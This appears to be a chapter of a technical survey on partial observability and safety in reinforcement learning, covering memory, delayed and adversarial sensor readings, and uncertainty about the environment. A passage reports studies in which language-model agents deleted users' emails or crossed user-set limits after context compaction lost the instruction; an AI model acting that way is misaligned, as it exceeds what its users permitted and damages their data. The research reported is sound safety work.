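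Remembering the most recent observations is a simpler design, but it is less efficient here. The cart's window would have to reach back to the last end of the track it visited, so a longer track needs a longer window, while the single bit works for a track of any length. The memory has to contain the one event that separates the look-alike states, but a fixed window discards events by age, regardless of their importance.

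Many agents learn what to remember. A recurrent neural network carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next and updates them with each new input. Training adjusts how the network makes these updates so that the agent earns more reward, but this does not always teach the network to keep different situations apart.

*A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (El Asri and Trischler, 2019) tested this in a maze with three junctions. At the first junction, turning right gives a reward of −0.5 and leads to a second junction, where the best move gives 0.7. Turning left gives −0.7 and leads to a third junction, where the best move gives 1. The best plan is therefore to turn left first, for a total reward of 0.3 instead of 0.2. At both later junctions, the best move is to turn right.

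The networks received the exact junction as input at every step, so any aliasing had to arise inside them. The LSTM, a type of recurrent network, failed to learn the best plan in 14 of 50 runs, and the GRU, another type, failed in 10. In the failed runs that El Asri and Trischler describe, the network gave the two later junctions nearly the same hidden state. An agent that can't distinguish the two junctions has no reason to accept the larger penalty for turning left.

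The failures occurred because the two junctions had the same best move. When El Asri and Trischler changed the rewards so that the junctions had different best moves, the LSTM never failed and the GRU failed 4 times. In a harder version, where each move consisted of two symbols, the network failed in 46 of 50 runs when the junctions had the same best moves, in 15 when only the first symbol of the best move was the same, and in 5 when the best moves differed entirely.

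These networks learned by policy gradient, a method that directly raises the probability of actions that led to high reward. When two states have the same best action, this method pushes the network towards the same output for both, so it can easily come to represent them the same way. Networks that learned to estimate the value of each action failed less often, in 5 runs for the LSTM and 2 for the GRU. The junctions have different values, so a network can't represent them the same way and still estimate both correctly. El Asri and Trischler attribute the failures of these value-estimating networks to insufficient exploration. A bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied cut the policy-gradient failures from 14 to 6 for the LSTM and from 10 to 1 for the GRU.

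The mistake in the maze reduces the reward by only 0.1 units, but a similar mistake on a road could do much more harm. A car may drive the same way along a straight road whether the surface is dry or icy, so a network trained on that behaviour could merge the two cases. At the next bend, the car would need to know whether the road is icy, but the network would no longer hold that information. *Towards Safe World Models* makes the general point that a compressed memory can be good enough to earn a high average reward, or to reconstruct a camera image, and still lack the information needed to predict a hazard.

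An agent can avoid these losses by computing its belief with Bayes' rule, which is known as filtering. But a wrong model still produces a wrong belief, as it did for the rover with the poorly measured sensor. Suppose a warehouse robot sees that an aisle is empty and then works elsewhere for 30 steps. According to its model, a person enters the aisle with probability 0.001 per step, so the robot estimates a 3% chance that someone is there. If the true rate is 0.02 per step, the chance is about 45% (assuming nobody leaves). The robot badly underestimates the risk even though it has forgotten nothing. *Towards Safe World Models* calls such outdated memory stale.

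A model that rules something out altogether is worse. If the robot's model assigns zero probability to a person entering, the robot's belief that a person is present stays at zero whatever it observes, because Bayes' rule updates a belief by multiplying its old probability, and zero times anything is zero.

### How much history is enough

A fixed window is still attractive because an agent can treat each possible window as a state and use standard methods for MDPs. How much safety the agent loses by ignoring everything older is an open question. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, October 2026) gives an answer for constrained training, where the agent must keep its expected total cost below a limit.

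Their answer relies on an assumption called filter stability. Take two agents with different histories, h and h′, and let b and b′ be their beliefs. Both agents now take the same action and receive the same observation. Filter stability requires that their beliefs move closer together by at least a fixed proportion κ, between 0 and 1:

distance(b_new, b′_new) ≤ (1 − κ) × distance(b, b′)

The distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two beliefs assign to any event. It is 0 for identical beliefs and 1 for beliefs that have no possible state in common. With κ = 0.3, ten shared steps reduce any initial disagreement to at most 0.7^10 of its original size, which is less than 3%, so what happened before those steps has little influence on the agent's belief.

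Zaccaria and colleagues compare the real environment with a truncated model in which only the last l actions, and the observations around them, count. They prove that the expected total cost of a policy differs between the two by at most

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)²

and the same bound holds for reward. The cost per step lies between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 the total can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The table gives the bound for κ = 0.3, along with the number of different windows for an agent with five observations and four actions.

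| Window length l | Bound δ(l) | Possible full windows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 800,000 |
| 10 | 5.65 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 20 | 0.16 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 30 | 0.0045 | 5 × 10³⁹ |

At l = 4, the bound exceeds the highest possible cost, so it is useless. At l = 10, it still allows an error of more than half that maximum. By l = 20, it is tight enough for many purposes, but no computer can store a separate table entry for each window. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) extends the theory of finite memory to neural networks, which do not need such a table.

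A policy can meet the cost limit in the truncated model but far exceed it in reality, because the model computes its belief as if the run had begun at the start of the window. Suppose a motor starts without a fault and has a 1% chance per step of developing a permanent one that no sensor can detect. After 50 steps, the chance of a fault is about 39%, but a model with a ten-step window still puts it at about 10%, however long the motor has been running. If running a faulty motor costs 1 per step, the model estimates an expected cost of about 0.10 for a step whose true expected cost is 0.39.

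The remedy is to set a stricter limit in the truncated model. Zaccaria and colleagues show that any policy with a cost of at most d − δ(l) in the truncated model also meets the real limit d. This works only if δ(l) is small. With κ = 0.3 and a real limit of 0.692, the stricter limit is about 0.53 for a window of 20. For a window of 10 it is negative, so no policy can satisfy it.

The guarantee for their learning algorithm is weaker than this result for individual policies. The algorithm produces a long series of policies, and the guarantee covers only their average cost. One policy can exceed the limit if others stay below it, and there is no guarantee for the last policy, which a designer would normally want to deploy.

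The algorithm was tested on a seven-by-seven grid. The agent had to cross from the left edge to a goal on the right while limiting its visits to unsafe cells. It did not know its position and received only one of five observations: safe, edge, near-hazard, unsafe or goal. A random action replaced its chosen action 30% of the time, and a random observation replaced the correct one 10% of the time. Each step in an unsafe cell counted as 1 before discounting, and the limit on the discounted total was 0.692.

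| Information available to the policy | Reward | Cost (limit 0.692) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only (l = 0) | 1.60 | 1.37 |
| l = 1 | 1.89 | 1.23 |
| l = 2 | 2.75 | 1.02 |
| l = 3 | 3.18 | 0.99 |
| l = 4 | 3.33 | 0.93 |
| Full history, planned with a known model | 3.43 | 0.68 |
| True position, planned with a known model | 4.16 | 0.69 |

Longer memory made the agent safer and more successful, but even with the longest window its cost was 34% over the limit. The learning algorithm had exact values for each policy in the truncated model, so errors in estimating those values did not cause the excess. Some of the excess may come from poor early policies, because the figures average all 10,000 policies from training.

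Zaccaria and colleagues used the real limit in the truncated model for these runs because computing the stricter limit requires κ, which they did not assume to be known. In a separate test with l = 3, they tried three stricter limits between 0.336 and 0.573. These reduced the real cost but also the reward. A designer who does not know κ can still tighten the limit by trial and error, but has no proof that the result is safe.

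The last two rows of the table show how much reward the agent loses when it doesn't know its position. At about the same cost, the policy that could see its position earned 21% more reward than the policy with the full history. The full-history policy was more cautious. In some unsafe cells it tended to head for the edge of the grid, while the other policy would go through the central corridor.

### When an early warning matters forever

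Filter stability is a demanding assumption. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, show that it holds if every state leads to every other state in one step with probability at least α, whatever the agent does, and produces every observation with probability at least β. With S states, κ is then at least Sαβ.

Noisy observations can help because forgetting an old observation does less harm when no single one is decisive. A perfectly clear observation can settle a question permanently, and an agent that later forgets it loses information that would have stayed valid. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) likewise requires transitions that mix the states well and observations that are noisy enough. Informative observations can also help. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret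 Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* cites work that derives filter stability from observability, which roughly means that different beliefs lead to noticeably different observations. Forgetting then does little harm because the agent will soon learn the same information again from new observations.

The values of κ that these conditions guarantee can be very small. Jordan and Kamgarpour test their method on a problem with two states, α = 0.05 and β = 0.025, so κ is at least 0.0025. With κ at that minimum, the bound takes about 277 steps to halve. In their simulations, the value of the best policy rose as the window grew from one step to five, so real agents may need much less memory than the bound suggests.

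The condition on transitions requires that every state can lead directly to every other, whatever the agent does. Every action then has at least a probability α of leading directly to an unsafe state, so no state is recoverable in the strict sense. The condition excludes every environment in which an agent could be certain of staying safe, so a guarantee that depends on it can only concern average cost.

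*Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2025), which proved an earlier bound for reward alone, says that filter stability prevents the system from being trapped in a subset of states. This is slightly too strong, because the faulty motor is a trap and still satisfies the assumption with κ = 0.01. Every run ends in the same trap, so the starting point gradually stops mattering. Two separate traps do break the assumption. In the Tiger problem, an agent certain it is with the treasure and one certain it is with the tiger will still disagree completely after any number of identical dark steps.

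The same happens with any early warning about something that never changes. For example, a sign at the entrance to a valley might show which of two bridges at the far end is rotten. The bridges are 50 steps away, and nothing along the path repeats the warning. An agent whose window covers only the last 30 steps has to guess when it arrives, so it falls in half the time. The truncated model predicts this risk correctly, but it doesn't show that the agent could avoid the risk entirely by storing one bit of memory. A 60-step window would be long enough for this valley, but the problem would return in any valley longer than the window.

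Language-model agents now run into this problem in ordinary office work. These models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces the history with a summary, which is called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it at the start not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterwards.

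Only 25 of the 100 summaries included the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted it, and in 2 of the other 25. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, unauthorized deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13. So forgetting explains much of the failure, but an agent can also disregard an instruction that is still in its context.

Wang and colleagues then inserted instructions into long conversations and records of agents at work, and tested how many remained after the history was shortened in several ways. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved none of the instructions in the three main sets of tests. In records of real programming tasks, the same method preserved 17.5%, because the agent had sometimes restated an instruction within those five turns. Extracting the instructions and storing them separately from the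 summary preserved more than 90% in the three main sets.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of shortening an agent's history from the effect of losing the limits the user had set. Agents with the full history never crossed those limits, and neither did agents with a shortened history that included them. When the shortened history left the limits out, agents crossed them in 87% of runs.

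Storing rules separately works when someone can say in advance what an important rule looks like. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) takes a more general approach and designs the memory around safety. For each memory value, the method records which environment states are still possible. It then searches for values from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely by choosing suitable actions and memory updates. In the valley, "left bridge rotten" and "right bridge rotten" would both qualify, because in each case the agent knows which bridge is safe. "Unknown" would not qualify if the agent has to cross, so the method would reject any plan that lets the agent forget the sign on the way.

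## Wrong, late and manipulated sensor readings

Good memory does not help an agent if the readings it stores are wrong. A sensor may report a false value, an outdated value or nothing, and an attacker may alter its output. An agent can account for many of these faults when it updates its belief, but only if its observation function describes them correctly.

### Repeated readings that add no information

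Random noise is the easiest fault to deal with because independent errors tend to cancel out. If a distance sensor's readings have a standard deviation of 1 metre, the average of 100 readings is typically wrong by only 10 centimetres. Averaging does not remove bias, so if a sensor always reads 1 metre too far, the average of 100 readings will also be 1 metre too far.

Many real sensor errors are neither fully independent nor constant. After one reading of "sound", the rover at the frozen lake estimates the probability of weak ice at 0.077, and it should cross only if that probability is below 0.048. A second, independent reading of "sound" would lower it to 0.027, because weak ice would have the weight 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.018 and sound ice 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648. Crossing would then earn 0.43 on average.

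Suppose the sensor's errors come from fog on its lens that does not clear between readings. If the fog made weak ice look sound the first time, it will do so again. The second reading therefore adds no information, so the true risk is still 0.077 and crossing loses 0.62 on average. A rover that treats the readings as independent calculates a risk of 0.027 and crosses. Each repeated reading lowers its estimate further, and after five identical readings it would put the risk at about 0.001.

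If the second reading repeats the first with probability c and is otherwise independent, two readings of "sound" justify crossing only when c is below 0.375. The rover could wipe the lens or use a different kind of sensor. Its designer could also include the lens's condition in the hidden state, so that the rover's belief covers both the ice and the fog.

Missing readings, known as dropout, cause a similar problem when software fills the gap with the last value it received, because the agent may then count one old reading several times. Ignoring the gap can also be a mistake, since a missing reading may be informative. Suppose the rover's sensor returns nothing 10% of the time over sound ice and 40% of the time over weak ice. After two independent readings of "sound", a missing reading raises the probability of weak ice from 0.027 to 0.1. A rover that ignored the gap would cross when it should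 go around.

### Acting on an old state

A reading can be accurate when the sensor takes it and wrong by the time the agent acts. The car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second needs 20 metres to stop. Suppose its agent orders full braking when the reported distance reaches 20 metres, but the brakes respond 0.2 seconds after the measurement. The car travels 4 metres in that time, so it starts to brake 16 metres from the wall and hits it at about 9 metres per second.

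Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network…*, give the stopping distance for a car with speed v, maximum deceleration a and delay L as

d = v² / 2a + vL

The car therefore has to start braking when the reported distance is 24 metres. The delay may come partly from the sensor, partly from computing the action and partly from carrying it out, but *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) notes that only the total matters for the decision.

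An old reading can also fit several present states. Suppose the agent receives a reading from 0.2 seconds ago that puts the car 24 metres from the wall, moving at 20 metres per second. If the car has kept its speed since then, it is now 20 metres from the wall and must brake fully at once. If it has already been braking fully, it is 20.2 metres away at 18 metres per second and will stop 4 metres short of the wall. The agent can tell these cases apart only if it knows what it did after the reading was taken.

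The standard remedy is to add those actions to the agent's input. With a delay of Δ steps, the input becomes

xₜ = (sₜ₋Δ, aₜ₋Δ, …, aₜ₋₁)

When sensor readings arrive late, an agent can choose its next action using the last state it observed and every action it has taken since. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) explains that this input restores the Markov property, and that the best policy for the problem redefined with this input is also the best for the original delayed problem. The agent may still do worse than it would without the delay, because it cannot know about random events since the last reading.

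The number of possible inputs grows quickly with the delay. With four actions and a delay of ten steps, each observed state can produce about a million different inputs. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, Alves Neto (2026) warns that these larger inputs can make learning less efficient.

Delay can also make a safety filter fail. The robot whose filter limits its approach speed, in metres per second, to its distance from an obstacle, in metres, can crash if the filter's commands take effect half a second late. If it starts from rest 2 metres away and always moves at the highest speed the filter allows, it hits the obstacle about 1.4 seconds after it starts moving. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) explains that checking the present state is inadequate because commands already sent, which can't be changed, will control the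 robot until the new command takes effect. The filter has to check the state it predicts for the time when the new command takes effect.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) instead builds shields, which remove dangerous actions, for the longest delay the designer expects. A later thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), describes tests of such shields in simulated encounters with pedestrians and other cars. It defines the controllability of a state as the longest delay under which it still counts as safe. For the car travelling at 20 metres per second, 24 metres from the wall, controllability is 0.2 seconds.

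Performance may collapse suddenly as the delay grows. Weng and Yun tested driving networks in a simulated town with different added delays. At delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the cars collided in 0–25% of runs, depending on the network and its settings. At 200 milliseconds, they collided in 83–100% of runs. For delays of 100 milliseconds or more, Weng and Yun also made the interval between decisions as long as the delay, so less frequent control may explain part of the collapse.

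Reducing delay can make readings less accurate. In simulated driving, networks processed smaller images faster but missed more red lights. In one test, red-light violations fell from 42 with small images throughout to 15 with full resolution only near traffic lights. The network switched resolution on a signal from the simulator.

In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) studied cars that share their positions and sensor data by radio. They delayed these messages during training and added a shield with wider safety margins to allow for outdated information. In 50 simulated test episodes with a delay of two steps, this combination led to 2 collisions, compared with 42 without the shield. An earlier method that had a shield but ignored delays in training led to 15, and a method that trained with random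 observation noise led to 10.

Training with delays was therefore far from sufficient without the shield. It is less clear how much this training added, because the earlier method may have differed in other ways. The full method had no collisions when the delay varied randomly between zero and five steps. It also had none in tests on physical one-tenth-scale cars, but the radio delay in those tests was only 10–20 milliseconds, while Smith and colleagues give 50–200 milliseconds for production networks.

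Varying delays can also make readings arrive out of order. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* finds that giving the agent a stack of recent observations is not enough for reliable performance when this happens. Its method uses a learned model of the environment to update the agent's belief as each reading arrives.

### When an attacker chooses the error

An attacker can choose the most harmful sensor error at each step, whereas noise and delay occur regardless of what would harm the agent most. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model this with a state-adversarial MDP, which adds to an ordinary MDP a set B(s) of the false states that the attacker may report when the true state is s. This set might contain every position within a metre of the true one, for example.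 The attacker changes only the observation, and the environment still moves on from the true state, so a car that trusts a false GPS position may drive into a wall.

The value of a policy under the worst attack is

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a)

The policy chooses its action from the reported state ŝ, but Q(s, a) gives the value of that action in the true state s, assuming the attack continues. The attacker chooses how to alter the readings after seeing the policy, so a POMDP's fixed observation probabilities cannot describe the attack. If the attack followed one fixed rule, the problem would be an ordinary POMDP.

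Randomizing sometimes helps, as it does with aliased states. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the best policy for the unaltered MDP gets no reward under attack, while a policy that acts at random still gets some. They also prove that sometimes no policy is best in every state, because protecting the agent in one state can reduce its reward in another.

Tiny changes to many inputs can flip an action because their effects add up. A simple network might decide whether to brake by adding up 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and braking if the total is positive. An attacker who changes every pixel by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the total reduces it by about 0.39. Changes in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only 0.004. A network that copes well with random noise can therefore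 still be easy to attack.

Zhang and colleagues found that small, deliberate changes to trained agents' observations can greatly reduce their performance. An agent that played the video game Pong perfectly, scoring +21, dropped to the lowest possible score of −21 when they changed each pixel by at most 1/255. For a simulated one-legged robot, random noise lowered the average reward by 8%, while the strongest attack under the same limit on error size lowered it by 77%.

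The limit applies to each reading separately, so the harm can build up. Suppose an altered image makes a car steer 5 centimetres the wrong way at every step. After 20 steps, the car is a metre off course, although no single image was altered by more than the limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that an attack can reduce a policy's value by at most

2 [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] × R_max × D

where R_max is the largest possible reward or penalty for one step. D is the most that an allowed alteration can change the probability of any set of actions. The factor 1 − γ appears squared because the attack can continue for many steps and each wrong action can affect many later ones. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the bound is about 19,800 × D. Since no two policies can differ in value by more than 200, the bound is useful only if D is below about 1%. For a policy that always picks one action, D is 1 if an attacker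 can flip that action in even a single state.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, studied agents that had learned to respect a safety limit and found that attacks designed to increase their reward were effective at making them unsafe. Such agents have usually given up some reward to stay within the limit, so an attacker can push them over it by leading them back towards the higher reward. Anyone who monitors only the reward will see nothing wrong. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) adds that keeping a controller's design secret may not protect it.

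### Training on attacks or on whole sets of readings

One defence is adversarial training, in which the agent practises with altered observations. Zhang and colleagues found that the simple version often fails because it makes learning unstable. They had more success penalising the largest change that any allowed alteration could cause in the policy's output. The table gives average rewards for the one-legged robot.

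| Training | No alteration | Random noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Attacks on half of all steps | 174 | 141 | 42 |
| Penalty on changes in output | 3,704 | 3,709 | 1,224 |

These results cover only the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried, and a stronger one might exist. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) aimed for a guarantee against every attack within the limit. Their method passes the whole set of possible readings through the network instead of sampling altered readings.

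Suppose a distance reading of 3 and a speed reading of 2 may each be wrong by up to 0.1. A network unit that computes 2 × distance − 3 × speed returns 0 for the reported values, but its output could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5 across the possible readings. Calculating the exact set of possible outputs for a full network is NP-hard, so the method uses a simpler, slightly larger set that is certain to contain them all. Training raises the estimated value of the action at the centre of this larger set and penalizes the set's width, so the agent learns to respond in nearly the same way to all the possible readings.

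Narrow sets of possible actions also make the agent easier to verify. Starting from a known state, the verification software calculates every state the system could reach if a new error of any allowed size occurred at each step. The software overestimates this set of states, so a wide range of possible actions soon makes the result too loose to prove anything.

Wendl and colleagues trained their agents with errors of up to 0.1 in each measurement. For a drone moving vertically, they could verify stable flight over three seconds with errors of up to 0.15 (15 centimetres in height and 15 centimetres per second in speed). Across the tasks, they could verify agents with errors up to nine times larger than other training methods allowed. Agents trained on attacks resisted the kind they had trained on, but their verified rewards were no better than those of ordinary agents. A low verified reward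 may only mean that the calculation was too loose, so it does not prove that these agents would fail.

The guarantee made one version of the drone agent fly more cautiously and take longer to reach its target height. The verified networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and no available software could verify the one-legged robot.

### Faults that a limit on error size does not cover

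The guarantee holds only if the errors stay within the limit and the model of the system's motion is correct. Even a short delay can push the errors past the limit. At 20 metres per second, a delay of less than 8 milliseconds causes a position error of 15 centimetres. A wider limit would cover longer delays, but the agent might then have no action that is safe for every reading in the set.

If the limit is wider than the real errors, training can also remove a distinction that the agent needs. For example, if a sensor gives slightly but reliably different readings for sound and weak ice, a penalty on responding differently to similar readings may teach the rover to treat both alike.

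Besides small errors in a number, the agent's software may fail to detect a person or misunderstand what has just happened. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) recounts that the taxi ran her over and stopped, but its software had classified the collision as a side impact. Almost at once, the taxi began to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce the risk of another crash, and dragged her about 6 metres. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that a location error contributed, because the taxi did not recognize that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, so the information had reached the taxi.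 The taxi used machine learning to predict where pedestrians would go, but reinforcement learning is not known to have been involved in the accident.

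## Facts about the environment that training never revealed

An agent with perfect sensors can still lack a fact it needs, because training covers only a limited number of situations. After training, several possible environments may fit everything the agent has experienced but differ in what its next action will do. The agent can't tell which of them it is in, so the true environment is a hidden variable. Unlike drift into rarely visited states, this problem can occur in a state that looks ordinary.

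### Several environments fit the same training

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos, it learns to read every map perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to rely on maps. If it then reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would have worked better.

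The map shows exactly where the otters are, so the task is fully observable in the usual sense. Their location is hidden from the robot only because the robot has not seen enough maps to know how to read this one.

Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. It starts with a prior probability for each environment M that might be the true one. Bayes' rule combines this prior with the training data D to give a posterior, P(M | D). In each episode, chance picks one environment from the posterior, and the agent acts in it until the end without knowing which one it is. The full state is the pair (M, s), of which the agent observes only s. The best policy maximizes

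J(π) = E[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M | D)

where J_M(π) is the expected reward of policy π in environment M. If the prior is correct, J(π) is exactly the reward the agent can expect after training. An MDP in training has therefore become a POMDP in deployment, and the best policy will usually need memory.

### Why a fixed policy keeps failing

Suppose an agent has to leave a building by one of two doors. Only one opens, and the agent is 70% sure it is door A. The agent had learned which door to use in every training building, so it never had to deal with a locked one. A policy that always tries A never gets out in 30% of new buildings, while a policy that switches after one failure always gets out by the second try.

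| Policy | Gets out | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 70% of the time | – |
| Coin toss at every try | eventually | 2 |
| A with probability 0.6 at every try | eventually | 1.92 |
| A, then B | always | 1.3 |

The third policy is close to the best policy for an agent without memory. Ghosh and colleagues show that, without discounting, such an agent should choose each option in proportion to the square root of its probability.

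Another experiment tested the same idea with photographs of clothing. The agent had to guess which of ten labels applied to a photograph, lost 1 point for each wrong guess, and could guess up to 20 times. It was trained with deep Q-learning on 10,000 photographs. With new photographs, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label until it ran out of guesses. Two variants did better on the new photographs. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely. All three performed equally well in training, so the problem did not show up in the training scores.

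A policy that is optimal in almost every possible environment can also do badly on average. Suppose an action earns 1 per step in 99% of the environments and loses 200 per step in the other 1%. Always taking it loses 1.01 per step on average. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between this action and doing nothing loses half as much.

Randomness helps only where the agent is uncertain, and adding it elsewhere can hurt. In another of their examples, the goal is at either the far left or the far right of a branching tree. An agent without memory should toss a coin at the first fork and then keep going the same way, which succeeds half the time. With 20 forks and a 10% chance of a wrong turn at each fork after the first, it would succeed only 7% of the time.

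Evidence from trained agents is mixed. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested trained networks on new levels of Procgen, a set of video games whose levels are generated by a program. Each network played both by sampling from its action probabilities and by always taking the most probable action.

| Game | Sampled action | Most probable action | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
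| Miner | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Heist | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.15 |
| FruitBot | 22.89 | 25.79 | −2.66 |

In Miner and Heist, the fixed choice did worse than random play, possibly because the agent kept repeating a failed route. But it also did badly on the training levels of both games, so unfamiliar levels can't be the whole explanation. The training budget was small, and the experiment did not isolate the cause.

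### Using disagreement as a sign of ignorance

Nobody can compute the posterior over all possible video games, so Ghosh and colleagues approximated it. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies, each on its own random selection of the training levels. To form a combined policy, it takes the highest probability that any of the four gives each action, then rescales these values to sum to 1. If all four give "left" a probability of 1, the agent goes left. If two give "left" a probability of 1 and the other two do the same for "right", the agent picks each half the time. Training penalizes each policy for departing too far from the combined one.

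In 2021, researchers trained agents on 200 levels of each of four Procgen games and tested them on new levels. LEEP beat PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, the PPO agent got worse at new levels as training went on, and eventually did worse than the random policy it had started from. LEEP avoided this decline.

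Later results for LEEP were less favourable. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) ran it on all 16 Procgen games. Its average score on new levels beat PPO's in only three. In Miner it scored 1.1, compared with 7.8 for PPO. LEEP divides its training steps among four policies, so it may have needed more steps.

The paper's own method, ExpGen, trains ten policies to earn reward and a separate policy to visit as many different states as possible. When too few of the ten agree on an action, the exploring policy takes over for a random number of steps. The table shows the share of new levels solved after training on 200 levels.

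| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 56% | 66% | 83% |
| Heist | 24% | 45% | 74% |

Exploration skills carried over to new levels much better than reward-seeking skills. In Maze, the exploring policy scored 1.7% lower on new levels than on training levels, while a policy trained for reward scored 38.8% lower.

### When the wrong door is lethal

All these methods recover from a mistake by trying something else. Suppose the wrong door now opens onto a lift shaft. Trying A destroys the agent in 30% of buildings, so it can't switch doors afterwards. Tossing a coin is even riskier, as it was for the car in fog. Zisselman and colleagues themselves warn that exploration after training needs limits when a wrong action could be disastrous.

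The epistemic POMDP's objective still gives a sensible answer, which is to wait. With the same rewards as the rover at the frozen lake (1 for the right door, −20 for the wrong one and 0 for waiting), trying door A earns −5.3 on average. But waiting is not the best action in either building, so an algorithm that learns the best policy for each and then combines them may never select it. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best memoryless policy can consist entirely of actions that are suboptimal in every possible environment. LEEP's penalty for disagreement could in theory push all its policies towards waiting, but only if the penalty outweighed each policy's expected reward from its own door.

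If the agent can't wait and has no other information, no algorithm can keep it safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem: one action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. The paper groups existing solutions by whether they assume that every error is recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge, or that it can get help. Some guarantees avoid the problem by judging the agent only on the states it reaches, so an agent in Hell counts as successful because nothing it could do there would be better.

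### One policy for every environment on a list

Prior knowledge may be a list of possible environments. A multi-environment MDP represents this list with one set of states and actions and a separate transition function for each environment. In *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023) look for a single policy that reaches a target with probability 1 in every environment on the list, regardless of how likely each environment is. For the lethal doors, no such policy exists, even if the agent is 99.9% sure of door A.

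In one example, an agent must say which of three environments it is in. It can first ask two questions, each answered "switch" or "stay", and these are enough for it to be certain. If the first answer is "switch", the agent is in environment 1. Otherwise, the second answer distinguishes environment 2 ("switch") from environment 3 ("stay").

Once a response has ruled out an environment, the agent never has to reconsider it, because the environment does not change. In a general POMDP, by contrast, an aisle that was empty a minute ago may now have someone in it. Because the environment is fixed, deciding whether a suitable policy exists is easier than in a general POMDP (PSPACE-complete rather than EXPTIME-complete). The policy may still need memory that grows exponentially with the number of environments.

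The guarantee covers only environments on the list. If a fourth environment gave the same responses as the third but required a different answer, the agent would confidently give the wrong one. It could detect that the list was incomplete only if it observed something impossible in every environment it had not yet ruled out.

### Training in varied simulations

Designers who cannot list every environment often vary the simulator instead, changing friction or surface textures from one episode to the next. Ghosh and colleagues suggest this may work partly because it introduces partial observability during training, which the agent learns to cope with.

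Suppose the car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second is on a slippery road, where it can slow down by only 5 metres per second every second instead of 10. It needs 40 metres to stop instead of 20. If training covers every value from 5 to 10, a policy that ignores its history must always allow 40 metres to stop safely. A policy with memory could touch the brakes early, measure the effect and then decide how much distance to allow. Neither policy has trained for ice on which the car can slow down by only 2 metres per second every second and needs 100 metres to stop.

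*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that estimates hidden parameters, such as friction, from the transitions the agent experiences and uses the estimate to filter out risky actions. On simulated tasks, including under dynamics absent from training, the method balanced reward and safety better than earlier ones. But the estimate depends on relevant experience. For example, if a car has not braked or turned since the road froze, its recent transitions may contain no evidence of the ice.

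If training has too little variety, the agent can also learn to recognize its training environments instead of learning a general skill. Zisselman and colleagues trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes whose walls and goal were invisible. It solved 85% of them, but in new mazes it did about as well as a random policy. An agent can solve the training mazes by bumping into walls until it works out which one it is in.

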